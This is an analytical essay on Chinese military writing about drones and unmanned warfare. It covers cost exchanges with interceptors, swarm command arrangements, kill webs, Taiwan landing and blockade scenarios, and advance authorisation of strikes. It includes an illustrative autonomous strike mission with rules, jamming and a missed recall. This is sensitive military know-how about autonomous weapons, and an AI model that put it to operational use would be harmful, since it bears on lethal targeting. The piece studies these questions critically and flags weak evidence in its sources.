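| One Patriot | $4,000,000 | 80 | 200 |
| Two Patriots, to be surer of a hit | $8,000,000 | 160 | 400 |
| One interceptor drone | $20,000 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Two interceptor drones | $40,000 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Interceptor drones for 19 in 20, a Patriot for the last | $219,000 | 4.4 | 11 |

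A cheap interceptor removes almost all of the attacker's cost advantage, or reverses it. But as the last row shows, a defender who stops 95 per cent of the drones cheaply still pays several times what the attacker does, because the occasional Patriot accounts for most of the cost. Cheap defences therefore have to be almost everywhere to remove the attacker's advantage.

Chinese military academics expect defences against drones to improve. In January, Science and Technology Daily published *多国动作频频，无人作战力量强势崛起？* (2026) (roughly, "With many countries making moves, are unmanned combat forces surging?") by Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming of China's National Defense University. They expected low-cost drones to get through high-end defences by saturation, meaning that more arrive at once than the defender can engage. They also expected lasers, microwave weapons and the American Merops system, which uses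 AI to recognise and lock on to drones, to become lighter and more effective. Finally, they expected drones fighting drones to become normal. That would support the forecast that unmanned forces will take the lead role, since a defender who answers drones with drones also increases the unmanned share of the war.

The defender should compare the price of the missile with the damage the drone would have done, not with the price of the drone. Suppose a Shahed has an even chance of destroying its target, and a Patriot has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the Shahed. Firing the Patriot saves, on average, 45 per cent of the target's value, so a $4 million missile is worth firing if the target is worth more than about $8.9 million, as many radars, aircraft and power stations are. Firing it at a drone heading for an empty warehouse would be a waste, whatever the drone cost.

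The defender's limited stock of Patriots is a more serious problem than their cost. Patriots take a long time to make, and each one fired at a Shahed leaves one fewer to use against ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can stop. This makes the Shahed valuable to the attacker, but a drone that uses up the defences so that a missile can get through is playing a supporting role. Long, Yin and Sun present the exchange of Patriots for Shaheds as proof that drones now lead, but it fits a supporting role equally well.

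### Other lessons from Ukraine and Iran

The best evidence in Ukraine for the formula is how the role of drones changed during the war. Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, which examines Chinese commentary on the war, reports that experts from the PLA's Army Engineering University found Russia using small and medium drones mostly for reconnaissance and battlefield intelligence when the war began in 2022. Three or four years later, drones were causing most of the destruction near the front. If "lead" means performing the main strike task, drones there moved quickly from support to lead.

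Some Chinese engineers draw a stronger conclusion from the same war. In *Preliminary Analysis of the Structure of Land Unmanned Combat Systems Based on Mosaic Warfare*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026) observe that traditional land forces have suffered heavy losses in Ukraine and struggle to seize territory. They propose unmanned land systems built on "mosaic warfare", an American idea of assembling a force from many small, interchangeable pieces. The observation is fair, but drones are one of the main reasons that crewed forces struggle to advance. Ukraine has shown that drones can stop an army from taking ground, but that does not establish that unmanned forces can take and hold ground themselves, which matters more to an attacker than to a defender.

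Distance also makes it harder to apply Ukraine's lessons to a war over Taiwan, China's most discussed contingency. Most of the small drones behind the Ukrainian figures fly 10 to 20 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a force attacking across it would need larger, more expensive drones, or ships to bring the small ones closer.

Accounts for a more general audience leave out these complications. On 31 July 2026, a popular-science weekly on Science and Technology Daily's digital platform published a science-fiction novelist's survey of recent wars, under the page title *科幻照进现实* (roughly, "Science fiction shines into reality"). He compared the success of uncrewed weapons in these wars to mice toying with elephants. He reported that three American uncrewed boats had struck submarine and ship-repair facilities at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base on 13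 July, and that this was the first time the US military had used such boats to attack in combat. He also wrote that uncrewed boats had "easily" beaten Russia's Black Sea Fleet, that drones had turned the tank into a cowering turtle, and that small drones had destroyed early-warning aircraft and bombers on their own airfields.

Ukraine's unmanned systems had help in their attacks on Russia's Black Sea Fleet and bomber bases. Anti-ship missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in 2022, and crewed Ukrainian aircraft fired cruise missiles at the fleet's headquarters and ships in harbour. Before the drone attack on the bomber bases in June 2025, Ukrainian agents spent months getting the drones into Russia and hiding them in lorries. In each case unmanned systems delivered spectacular blows as part of a larger operation by people, which is roughly how the more cautious PLA writers think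 they should be used.

### Why the writers think the trend will continue

The examples reflect a general argument that Chinese writers make in parts. They say unmanned systems are cheap enough to use in large numbers, put no crew at risk, act fast, can operate for long periods and can go where people cannot.

Li Zuohu and Wang Kui argue for large numbers of cheap machines in a PLA Daily article of 26 November, *无人化作战中的“小大”之辩* (2026) (roughly, "The debate over 'small' and 'large' in unmanned operations"). They write that drones have broken the traditional belief that size determines fighting power, because one small machine can now scout, strike, jam or sabotage. They want the PLA to judge equipment by how accurately it completes a task, how well it survives and how much it consumes, instead of by tonnage, scale and total firepower. Many small groups, networked together, would then find the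 weak points of the enemy's system and bring the whole system down.

Li and Wang Kui give no figures or named battles, and size still matters, because a small drone carries a small warhead. The PLA's other ambitions also push prices up. In 2023 PLA Daily (解放军报) wanted drones that could keep up with crewed aircraft, and nobody will build one of those for $20,000. Pei and Shi accordingly expect expensive drones to rise together with cheap ones. Large numbers of drones also create a staffing problem if each one needs a pilot, which is why Pei and Shi take an interest in a Swedish exercise in which one soldier controlled a formation of a hundred.

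The premise that unmanned forces save lives is the hardest to dispute. According to CNA's study of future fighters, Chinese experts like that an unmanned system has "no fear" and can close in on a target. A commander can send it on a mission it will not return from. Unmanned forces save fewer lives than their name suggests, however, because the people have only moved back. A pilot flying a small drone in Ukraine sits within range of the enemy's drones, and both armies hunt each other's drone crews. Somebody must also carry the drones forward, repair them and occupy the ground they clear.

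The writers treat two separate claims about speed as one. The first is about decisions. Pei and Shi expect the tempo of operations to multiply until "discovery is destruction" becomes the norm. If machines are to react within seconds, people cannot approve every step, so this advantage depends on how much commanders delegate. The second claim is about the speed of the vehicles themselves, and their record is poor. A Shahed cruises at about 185 kilometres an hour, slower than many light aircraft. In 2023 the army's own newspaper, PLA Daily, judged that unmanned platforms were still relatively weak in performance and combat functions, and not yet suited to a fast, hard-fought battlefield, though the technology has improved since then.

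Endurance also depends on the machine. PLA Daily (解放军报) listed it in 2021 among the strengths of unmanned forces, along with stealth, striking speed and adaptability. Large drones can stay up for a day or more, while a small battery-powered quadcopter usually has to land within an hour. But large drones are also slow and conspicuous, and Turkish-made TB2s, which did well in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine, achieved far less once Russia had organised its air defences.

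Chinese experts in CNA's fighter study note that unmanned systems face fewer environmental restrictions. They have no one aboard who could black out in a tight turn or need air under water. But a drone that depends on a radio link cannot operate where the enemy jams it, and water blocks most radio signals. In these conditions, an unmanned system is useful only if it can complete its mission alone.

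Some machines have each of these advantages, but no single machine has them all. The Shahed is cheap and flies far, but it is slow, and its basic version can attack only a fixed position. A drone that can keep up with a fighter will be fast but probably too expensive to throw away. The premises support a forecast that unmanned systems will take over many particular tasks, one after another, but they give much weaker support to a forecast that these systems will take over from manned forces in general.

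The 2021 article also treated drone and counter-drone operations as a pair, and said that the defender has the wider range of tools, including old and new, cheap and expensive, and crewed and uncrewed systems. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Armenia used its own drones, mobile anti-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles against Azerbaijan's drones. Armenia lost that war, but PLA writers were already warning that opponents would try to take away the advantage drones gave.

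Some of the confidence comes from pressure to develop these forces quickly and has little to do with the battlefield. Zhang Xicheng compares preparing for intelligentized war to an exam question that is compulsory and that goes to whoever presses the buzzer first. He writes that in fields such as unmanned attack and defence, the country that gets in early will define the future, and one that is even slightly late will find it very hard to catch up. This argument for hurrying would apply even if nobody knew how well the machines would fight. It gives writers an incentive to treat the trend as settled, as does Xi's existing order to speed up development.

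### Wang Bing's objection

PLA Daily also prints a more restrained view. On 28 July 2026, eleven weeks before the explainer, it published Wang Bing's *于无人之境，砺胜战刀锋* (2026) (roughly, "Honing a winning blade where no one is aboard"). Wang Bing was struck by "Steppe Partner-2026", a joint exercise between the Chinese and Mongolian armies in which crewed and uncrewed forces practised attacking together against a live opponent. Drones scouted and struck, mixed groups assaulted and crossed obstacles, and troops cleared trenches. He concluded that unmanned equipment works best when a force builds it efficiently into the whole combat system.

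Wang Bing accepts that unmanned equipment has become an important factor in victory. But he argues that however automated the equipment and however large the unmanned force, it remains one component of the joint system and must serve joint operations. He writes that weapons still need brave and strong people to use them, and he calls unmanned intelligent forces "an extension of people, not a replacement".

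He describes the division of labour with two words that use the same characters in opposite order. People are good at 算计 (scheming), which is creative, flexible and hard to reduce to rules, while machines are good at 计算 (calculating), which is fast, precise and tireless. He argues that commanders should develop tactics that use both.

Wang Bing's rule is hard to reconcile with the formula, even if the formula describes only the future. His phrases "however automated" and "however large" are meant to cover later stages too, and he gives no level of machine intelligence at which the rule would lapse. Timing may still explain part of the difference, since he writes about an exercise that had just taken place and tells commanders how to train now, while Long, Yin and Sun use words like "gradually" and "increasingly".

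A simpler reason the two views are compatible is that the explainer's "protagonist" refers to who does the fighting, while Wang Bing's "component" refers to whose plan the fighting serves. In the airfield raid, the drones could make up most of the force and hit every target while the jets only protected them, and the drones would still be one component of a joint operation that people had planned. Long, Yin and Sun would agree, since they also insist that people are still behind the weapons. Wang Bing never claims that crewed units must keep the main strike task.

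The two articles would contradict each other if one claimed that unmanned forces could win a campaign by themselves, or that people should stop directing it, but neither does. Some of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample came close to this when they predicted that machines would replace people altogether, a prediction that "not a replacement" directly contradicts.

The two views still imply different training. An officer who takes the explainer's word "protagonist" seriously might spend the next training season learning to fly more drones. Wang Bing would have the same officer practise using drones together with infantry and artillery, as well as shooting drones down. He writes that every change in the spear brings a change in the shield, and that commanders cannot avoid the problem of countering unmanned forces.

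## What missions are they meant to carry out?

In October 2026 Wang Jun and Yan proposed the most ambitious mission in recent PLA writing, "unmanned precision-destruction operations". They want machines to find and cripple the vital points of an enemy's fighting system, from its command posts to its capacity to sustain a war. They argue that the traditional method, in which people direct strikes one step at a time, no longer suits a fast war between great powers. Unmanned platforms on land, at sea and in the air would be the main force, and they give crewed units no task.

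### From kill chain to kill web

In a kill chain, one sensor passes a target to one command post, which orders one weapon to fire. If any of them fails, so does the strike. A kill web connects many sensors, decision nodes and weapons so that any suitable one can take the place of another. Wang Jun and Yan describe a loop of four steps, which an attack on a coastal air-defence radar can illustrate:

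1. **Find.** Scout drones along the coast pick up the radar's signal and work out its position. A drone with a camera checks that it is not a dummy.
2. **Decide.** Software weighs the radar's value against that of other targets, checks which drones are near and still have weapons, and assigns the job.
3. **Strike.** Several drones arrive from different directions, some jamming the radar and others carrying explosives.
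4. **Assess.** A surviving drone inspects the result and the software estimates the damage. If the radar still works, the loop starts again.

Interchangeable units are appealing because they make the chain more reliable. If each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole chain works only 41 per cent of the time. With three such units at every step, it works 97 per cent of the time. This assumes that the units fail independently, which wouldn't be true if a jammer silenced all the scouts at once. The units must also be able to exchange data. Wang Jun and Yan call for common datalink standards and an end to barriers between unmanned forces in different domains, which suggests that the PLA hasn't achieved this yet.

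The writers name command centres, air-defence nodes and "war potential" (战争潜力) as targets. The first two are standard targets in the theory of system destruction. War potential usually means the industry, resources and people that a country could mobilise, and the writers do not say which parts they would attack. The targets could include arms factories, ports or power stations, which would extend the mission from the enemy's army to its economy.

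Some Chinese military writers want unmanned platforms cheap enough to lose in combat. They say designers should borrow from commercial technology, limit each machine to scouting, jamming or striking, and use modular assembly and 3D printing. They want commanders to then send the machines into the most heavily defended areas and accept losses to open a breach.

This is some evidence against an assessment that the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington published four months earlier. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) concluded that at least parts of the PLA favour sophisticated, survivable drones and play down the cheap ones that dominate in Ukraine. Wang Jun and Yan plainly do not share that preference. However, one article does not refute the assessment, because ISW judges the PLA by what it does. ISW would expect a real change of course to show up in purchases,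 large-scale training of drone pilots and new drone companies within ordinary brigades.

Wang Jun and Yan also want platforms that can operate without outside navigation or communication. They mention visual navigation, in which a drone compares its camera images with stored ones, and terrain matching, in which it measures the rise and fall of the ground below and looks for the same profile on a stored map. Jamming cannot stop either, but both need a landscape with features. The Taiwan Strait has none, so a drone crossing it would have to rely largely on its own motion sensors, whose errors grow with time, until it reached the coast.

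Independence also conflicts with the kill web, because once a drone loses contact, the software cannot give it a better target. The drone can only follow earlier instructions or coordinate with any neighbours still in range. Chinese analysts cited in CNA's fighter study worry that swarms depend on satellites and datalinks that nobody can count on in wartime. A drone that can manage alone needs better cameras and computing, which makes it more expensive to lose. Wang Jun and Yan do not discuss this trade-off. They name no battle, weapon or test result, so their article shows what they want the PLA to build, but not whether such a force would work.

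### Fleeting targets and deep infiltration

Zhao and Su, writing for sailors in People's Navy, are more specific about individual missions. They argue that ordinary drones, which follow a program or an operator's commands, adapt poorly and can attack only fixed or fairly slow targets. An intelligent drone could patrol an area for hours and strike a valuable target during the short time it was exposed. Because it would have received authority to strike before the mission, it would not lose time sending pictures to the rear and waiting for an order.

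Their example is the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020. They call the MQ-9 Reaper drone involved "semi-intelligent" and note that, with help from other intelligence, it was over the city in advance. The strike showed the value of waiting overhead. But people flew the Reaper by remote control and ordered the attack, so the strike offers little evidence about a machine that makes the decision itself.

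Their second mission is infiltration. Aircraft or artillery would scatter tiny robots deep in enemy territory, and the robots would fly or crawl to their targets, even inside a command post. There they could spy, set off explosives or release "high-energy chemical weapons" (the English translation's wording) to kill or injure key people. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

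Zhao and Su support this with a "highly intelligent" robot called "Killer Bee", which they say was on display at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2017. They describe it as smaller than a hand, equipped with cameras and "three explosives", and able to fly indoors in a swarm. This closely matches *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that campaigners against autonomous weapons showed at that conference. The drone in the film carries three grams of explosive, which may be the source of "three explosives". Zhao and Su seem to have taken a fictional weapon, meant as a warning about the future, and presented it as one that already existed.

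In both missions the machine would carry out the whole attack, which gives it the main strike task. They claim less for drones in the force as a whole, calling them an "effectiveness multiplier" within joint operations.

### Reconnaissance, relays and decoys

Scouting is the oldest mission for unmanned systems, and they usually do it to support other weapons. An August 2026 article in People's Daily Online's Japanese edition, *敵に勝利するための鍵を握る変数！* (roughly, "The variable that holds the key to defeating the enemy!"), describes unmanned operations as a new source of target information for the Rocket Force, whose missiles still destroy the targets. Researchers quoted by Liu in the South China Morning Post (SCMP) also expect drones to relay communications and refuel other aircraft.

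Writers from the navy's Dalian Naval Academy, whose 2023 article CNA summarises, want drones to warn ships of incoming missiles, which is a supporting role. A ship's radar cannot see beyond the horizon, so it detects low-flying missiles late. A radar 25 metres up could detect a missile flying 10 metres above the waves from about 33 kilometres away, which gives some 48 seconds' warning if the missile flies at 700 metres a second. A drone at 3,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile from more than 200 kilometres away, if its radar were powerful enough to pick it out from the waves.

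Decoys exploit the fact that an air-defence radar gives away its position when it transmits. PLA Daily (解放军报, 2021) used the example of the Bekaa Valley in 1982. Israel first located Syria's missile sites, then sent drones to trick the Syrians into switching on their radars. It then fired missiles that home in on radar signals, and soon destroyed more than ten sites. Azerbaijan did something similar in 2020 with old An-2 transport planes converted into drones. According to a PLA Daily article that CNA cites, the planes led Armenian forces to reveal the positions of their radars and guns.

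In both cases the drones made the attack possible and other weapons did much of the killing. A drone becomes the weapon itself when it dives into the radar. Wang Jun and Yan want to combine the two roles in one swarm, with some drones acting as decoys to wear down the defence while others strike.

### Swarms and motherships

Many Chinese writers expect unmanned forces to take over the main strike task by using swarms. The idea predates Xi's 2022 order. In 2017, the Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* described the PLA's interest in using swarms for "saturation assaults" on high-value targets.

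Some of the evidence supports using many drones at once rather than making them intelligent. A 2022 Chinese article cited by CNA draws on American simulations in which eight drones attacked a destroyer equipped with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, and an average of 2.8 got through. The article concludes that swarms can attack surface ships, but the drones might do as well if they simply arrived together, without coordinating.

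Wu Minwen, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, argues for real swarms. He says a swarm of thousands could lose hundreds of drones and still be able to fight, and commanders could mix types of drone to suit the mission. Algorithms would process more information than a human operator could. He also warns that an enemy might decipher the algorithms, and recommends different encryption for different parts of the swarm. Otherwise, an enemy who deciphered the software once could defeat every drone that used it.

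Most of these missions are still untested in war. ISW notes that AI-enabled swarms have not been widely used in Ukraine or the Middle East. Yet in March 2026 a PLA Daily article drew on those same wars to argue that swarms are the next stage of unmanned combat. The argument is reasonable, because jamming cuts the links between drones and their operators, and drones that coordinate among themselves might cope better. But the article is predicting that swarms will solve a problem seen in Ukraine, and the war there has not shown that they do.

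A mothership is a large aircraft or ship that carries small drones close enough to use. According to Chinese sources cited by ISW, the uncrewed Jiutian can coordinate 100 smaller drones. In 2023 the Chinese journal *Weapon* described an American plan for a flat-decked drone ship of 20,000 to 30,000 tons, and blamed the plan's failure on naval bureaucracy and the difficulty of controlling the drones from a ship. The crew of a ship whose main job was to carry drones forward and protect them would be supporting the machines, a role in which Chinese writing rarely describes crews.

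But a mothership puts many cheap drones inside one expensive target. The 2021 PLA Daily article recommends defeating enemy swarms by attacking their motherships and network nodes, and an enemy could attack China's swarms the same way.

### Uncrewed boats

Chinese naval specialists treat Ukraine's uncrewed boats as an important but conditional success. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Insights from Ukraine’s Asymmetric USV Operations* reviews their work. One group of specialists estimated that about half of Ukraine's boat attacks up to the end of 2024 achieved significant military results. The specialists admire the boats' low cost and simple construction, and note that the Magura V5 looks about as large on radar as a small bird. They also point out that Ukraine moved beyond suicide attacks by fitting boats for surveillance, jamming and shooting at aircraft.

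The same specialists found that every successful attack was a surprise attack at night. Small boats carry little fuel and handle badly in open water, so larger crewed ships would have to bring them closer to distant targets, which makes detection more likely. The boats also still depend on remote control, so jamming can leave them useless.

Ukraine's unmanned boats took a leading role partly because Ukraine had lost most of its conventional navy. China has the world's largest navy by number of ships, and its specialists mostly want unmanned boats to work with crewed ships, aerial drones and underwater vehicles under one command. One journal article proposed a support role for the boats, clearing mines and obstacles before a landing.

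Off Taiwan, the PLA could be in Russia's position, with large ships near a hostile coast. Chinese experts already worry about attacks by uncrewed boats on ports, shipyards, offshore energy sites and bases in the South China Sea, and an invasion fleet would be exposed too. They propose detection, barriers, jamming and gunfire, but each has a weakness. Russia has found boats by tracing their control signals, which would not work against a boat that steered itself. Many ship jammers cannot easily block satellite links, and rapid-fire guns soon run out of ammunition. Drones are another option, and China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows the PLA Army using them to find and attack an uncrewed boat.

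### Defence against drones

A May 2024 article in a Chinese electronics journal, summarised by CNA, divides defence against a swarm into four zones. The table adds the time a drone would take to cross each zone at 185 kilometres an hour, the Shahed's cruising speed.

| Distance from the target | What the defender does | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 km | Tracks the swarm with satellites, radar and high-flying drones; shells its launch sites | Depends on the launch point |
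| 200 to 50 km | Jams or deceives its communications; fires air-defence missiles | 49 minutes |
| 50 to 5 km | Uses microwaves, lasers, guns and armed drones | 15 minutes |
| Under 5 km | Keeps jamming and firing; uses smoke and false targets | 1.6 minutes |

The defender has plenty of time to respond if it detects the drones in the outer zones. But small drones are hard to spot, and those launched from nearby never pass through the outer zones, so the defender may have only the last few minutes before they arrive. Microwave weapons appeal to Chinese researchers because one burst can damage many drones at once, while a laser must target them one at a time.

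Unmanned systems have a supporting role in this plan, scouting and intercepting alongside radars, missiles and guns. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes a drill with a similar mix, which state television showed in October 2026. Lasers and microwaves disrupted a drone swarm, interceptor drones attacked the drones that got through, and guns fired at the rest.

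### Around Taiwan

The most detailed plan from Chinese writers is for a landing. In 2020, authors from the National University of Defense Technology divided the landing into three phases and assigned swarms tasks in each. The tasks below come from CNA's summary of their article, and the last column is an assessment of them.

| Phase | Tasks for swarms | Support or lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Watch the enemy and the sea around the fleet; deliver medicine, food and special equipment | Support |
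| Landing | Report changes ashore; lure and jam radars; destroy strongpoints; help hold the beachhead | Mostly support, with some strike tasks |
| After the landing | Clear obstacles; find targets for long-range weapons; protect crewed aircraft; form the front line in the most dangerous attacks | Lead in the most dangerous attacks, otherwise support |

The authors admitted that Chinese research on swarms was still theoretical. More recent articles keep to much the same division of labour. In February 2025, writers from two PLA universities proposed using drones for reconnaissance, early warning and precision strikes during a landing, and ship-launched swarms for fire support. The Dalian writers call drones the "killer weapon" of a future operation against Taiwan, but "effectiveness multiplier" would better describe their role in the three missions listed, which are early warning, reconnaissance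 and electronic warfare.

A June 2024 study gives unmanned systems a much larger role. PLA engineer Chen Huijie and colleagues simulated a blockade of a fortified island using only unmanned platforms. They did not name the island, but CNA says it is shaped roughly like Taiwan. High-flying drones kept watch, smaller ones checked targets at close range, armed drones attacked, and long-range missiles homed in on radio and radar signals. Once the force was large and varied enough, the drones could control the island and its waters, and adding more or better ones did not necessarily help.

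This simulation has no crewed units, so unmanned systems lead in every sense. But it assumes that most air-defence missiles cannot reach its highest drones, which fly above 20 kilometres, although some long-range missiles can. In a blockade, a drone can also threaten a merchant ship, but somebody still has to board the ship to inspect the cargo.

Outside analysts infer other uses from Chinese equipment and exercises. ISW thinks the PLA would probably use swarms to overwhelm air defences in Taiwan or at American bases, so that its missiles could get through and prepare the way for a landing. The swarms would then be a supporting force, even if they far outnumbered the missiles. Two Taiwanese air force officers, Lin Tzu-wei and Tsou Chih-yung, examine how drones might help seal off the Taiwan Strait in *中共無人機發展現況與封控臺海作戰運用* (roughly, "Chinese drone development and its use in sealing off the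 Taiwan Strait"). They draw on China's "Joint Sword" exercises because Xi has told the PLA to train where and how it expects to fight. This is sensible, but the exercises are also meant to intimidate Taiwan and may not show everything the PLA would do in a war.

The Taiwanese newspaper *Liberty Times* suggested that Chinese robot "wolves" could join swarms of uncrewed tanks to clear Taiwanese cities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Unveils New Unmanned Weapons Aimed at Taiwan at the Zhuhai Airshow*. A Chinese arms company had shown such a robot at the 2024 airshow, but that is weak evidence of a plan for street fighting.

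The PLA would also face enemy drones. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, described a "Hellscape" plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with unmanned systems if war came, though he later said drones would contribute to the outcome but not decide it. Du Wenlong, a former PLA officer who comments on state television, called the plan a "placebo" for Taiwan and said the United States could not build enough drones because China makes 75 per cent of the world's components. If he is wrong about American production, the PLA's landing fleet would have to defend itself against the same kind of mass attack that Chinese writers hope to use against Taiwan.

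## How would they change command relationships?

Drones attached to a PLA unit today have a simple place in the chain of command because they command nobody. Suppose an army brigade lends a drone platoon to one of its battalions for an attack. The battalion commander tells the platoon leader what to look for, and the platoon leader gives each pilot a sector to search. When a pilot finds an enemy gun, the battalion commander looks at the picture and decides whether to hit the gun and with what. The battalion's political officer shares responsibility for the unit, and the brigade commander can take the platoon back.

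Formations that pair crewed aircraft with drones keep the same order of rank but loosen control over the drones. In the formations that PLA Daily (解放军报) described in 2023, the crewed platform sets a starting state and an end state for each task, with limits on what happens in between. A pilot might tell a drone where to begin, where to finish and what height to stay below, then leave it to work out the route. More recent proposals extend this idea from a flight path to a whole attack.

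### Who decides inside a swarm

Chen and Stewart divide the ways of controlling drones into centralised, distributed and mixed. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, distinguishes four methods. Under centralised control, every drone reports to one planner, which assigns each a task. Under hierarchical control, squad-level controllers direct the drones and take orders from controllers above them. In the third method, drones reach a consensus by voting or bidding, and in the fourth they react to one another like birds in a flock.

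In a simplified example of bidding, three drones learn of a radar and calculate that they could reach it in four, six and nine minutes. They broadcast these times, and the four-minute drone takes the job. If the enemy shoots it down, the other two bid again and the six-minute drone goes. The messages are tiny, so a weak link is enough, whereas a central planner that receives video from 100 drones, at two megabits a second each, needs a link that can carry 200 megabits a second.

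The table compares what happens when an enemy jams the links.

| Arrangement | Who gives a drone its task | If the link to headquarters fails | If links between drones fail too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One planner at headquarters | No new tasks; each drone finishes its last order or follows a fallback, such as flying home | No further change |
| Hierarchical | A squad-level controller | Squads continue under their last orders | Drones lose their squad controller |
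| Distributed, by bidding or voting | The drones together | They keep sharing out the work | Each drone acts alone |
| Distributed, by reaction | Each drone, from what it observes | Little changes | Little changes while the drones can observe one another |
| Mixed | Headquarters when it can, otherwise the drones | The drones take over until the link returns | Each drone follows stored instructions |

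Scharre points out that the swarm arrangements that survive jamming best are also the hardest to predict. If jamming splits a swarm arranged this way in half, both halves may send a drone to the same radar, which wastes one. If headquarters then cancels the attack, one half may miss the order and carry on.

An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes a real swarm from a force in which one person manoeuvres many drones. The drones in a real swarm keep a shared picture of the situation up to date over short-range links. A force under one operator has a single point of failure, and its drones cannot all adapt at once when the situation changes.

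The Chinese Institute of Command and Control (2025) has published a technical standard that favours the mixed arrangement, *无人系统协同感知、决策与控制 总体架构* (roughly, "Overall architecture for collaborative sensing, decision-making and control in unmanned systems"). Universities and companies drafted the standard, which is not a PLA rule. It combines "centralised global optimisation" with "distributed autonomous decisions", and requires a machine that loses the network to carry out preset tasks using its own sensors and stored knowledge. When communication is patchy, groups use local information, preset rules or negotiation among themselves, then synchronise when the link returns. The standard includes a terminal through which operators can intervene, but it does not reserve any particular decision for them or specify whether a preset task may include firing a weapon.

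### Permission given in advance

A drone that is to strike after losing contact needs a commander's permission before the mission. Zhao and Su favoured such advance authorisation because asking for permission at the moment of action takes time. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026) built a broader theory of command on the same idea in a PLA Daily article of 12 November, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Grasping how combat systems evolve towards intelligence").

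Some Chinese military writers describe a change from "centralised control" to "empowerment by rules" (规则赋能). In the traditional tree-shaped structure, information goes up and orders come down one level at a time, which they consider too slow. They want commanders to concentrate on designing rules beforehand: common rules of engagement, limits on authority and a logic for cooperation. These rules would give decision-making power to a large number of "micro decision centres", which could then sense, judge, decide and act on their own.

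The article contains no example of such rules. The mission below is an illustration, not a PLA procedure. A commander sends eight drones against mobile air-defence radars near a defended coast and fixes these conditions before take-off:

- **Area:** a box 20 kilometres long and 10 wide.
- **Target types:** two models of military radar, and only while they are transmitting.
- **Time limit:** 02:00 to 04:00.
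- **Force limit:** no more than two drones for each radar.
- **Abort rule:** stop on a coded recall signal or at 04:00, whichever comes first, and ditch in the sea.

| Time | What happens | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The drones detect a signal that clearly matches a listed radar | The machines choose which drone attacks, and from where |
| 02:14 | The first drone hits; another photographs the damage | The machines decide whether to use a second drone |
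| 02:25 | Another signal matches only weakly | A person, who studies the data and refuses permission |
| 02:31 | A listed radar transmits from just outside the box | A person, because only the commander may extend the area |
| 02:40 | Jamming cuts the link to headquarters | The machines continue within the original limits |
| 02:50 | A third signal matches weakly | The commander's earlier instructions, if they cover the case |
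| 03:00 | Headquarters calls off the attack | A person, but the drones do not receive the order |
| 04:00 | The authorisation expires | The time limit stops the attack |

Sheng, Liang and Song propose something like the 02:25 step. Humans would review decisions at certain points in the chain and take over whenever the system has low confidence in its answer. By 02:50 this safeguard has failed because the drones cannot reach anyone. The commander must therefore decide before take-off what a drone should do about a doubtful target when it has lost contact.

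The recall at 03:00 is a harder problem. The time limit means that the drones can keep attacking for at most an hour after the recall, but even an hour is serious if headquarters recalled them because of a ceasefire. The commander could instead require the drones to receive a "continue" signal every ten minutes and to stop if it doesn't arrive. An enemy could then end the attack by jamming the signal. Better software does not remove this choice between drones that can miss a recall and drones that an enemy can stop, although a more jam-resistant link would make it arise less often.

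### Commanders further from the front

Under advance authorisation, officers do more of their work before the fight. Chinese writers were already moving in this direction when Iida surveyed their debate in 2020. The survey's updated English version, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), calls the expected norm "human-machine collaborative decision making", in which AI and human officers share command and each makes up for what the other lacks. The officers who withdrew from the front to command campaigns, the large operations that make up a war, would therefore share that command with AI.

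Chinese writers disagreed about how humans and machines would share command. Xu Chunlei and colleagues imagined a "command brain" that would join officer and machine, whereas earlier command software had been only an external tool. Li Minghai of China's National Defense University expected a "cloud brain" to connect scattered units and rebuild its network after a cyberattack. He thought that neural networks might eventually make decisions with no human involvement. Dong Jianmin argued that the vertical chain from high command to field units would stop being viable because human brains could not keep up with the information. He proposed a support system that would prompt commanders to decide based on the latest analysis.

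Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences came closest to setting out how people and AI would divide authority. They would give AI command in fast tactical actions such as missile defence, transfer some campaign planning to it, and keep it in an auxiliary role in strategy, where people would decide when fighting starts and ends. Even in tactical operations, they wanted people to take direct command when political sensitivity was high, the objective was special or the environment was complex. Most fights in a war over Taiwan would meet at least one of these conditions, so applying them literally would leave people in command of much of the tactical battle.

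Iida found no consensus on the division of roles, and not even a settled Chinese term for joint decision-making.

The articles of November 2026 are more definite about what officers would do. Sheng, Liang and Song describe people as changing from operators into "rule designers and final arbiters". They expect people to move from approving each step to supervising, and perhaps eventually to standing outside the loop. Many of Iida's writers had pictured an officer and a machine reaching a decision together. In the newer articles, the officer decides first and the machine later, possibly when the two are out of contact. It is hard to see how an officer can be the final arbiter of a strike that has already happened. By then, the officer can only assign blame and change the rules for next time, and Sheng, Liang and Song warn that opaque software makes responsibility difficult to assign.

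Twelve days later, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) described a similarly dispersed force in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (roughly, "Understanding how intelligentized war changes cognition"). Soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres would all be nodes that observe and judge without waiting for instructions. If the enemy knocked out a command post, the remaining nodes would share information to maintain a basic picture of the battle. But Zhang and Meng are writing about understanding the battle, and they do not claim that every node may also open fire.

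Zhang Guangshan and Meng also expect databases of past wars and exercises to turn the art of command from the sudden insight of a few geniuses into a shared resource. The Chinese fighter experts cited by CNA wanted to keep a pilot in the formation partly for that art. If software could store some of it, inexperienced officers would become more useful, which matters to a military with little recent combat experience, and experienced officers would become easier to replace.

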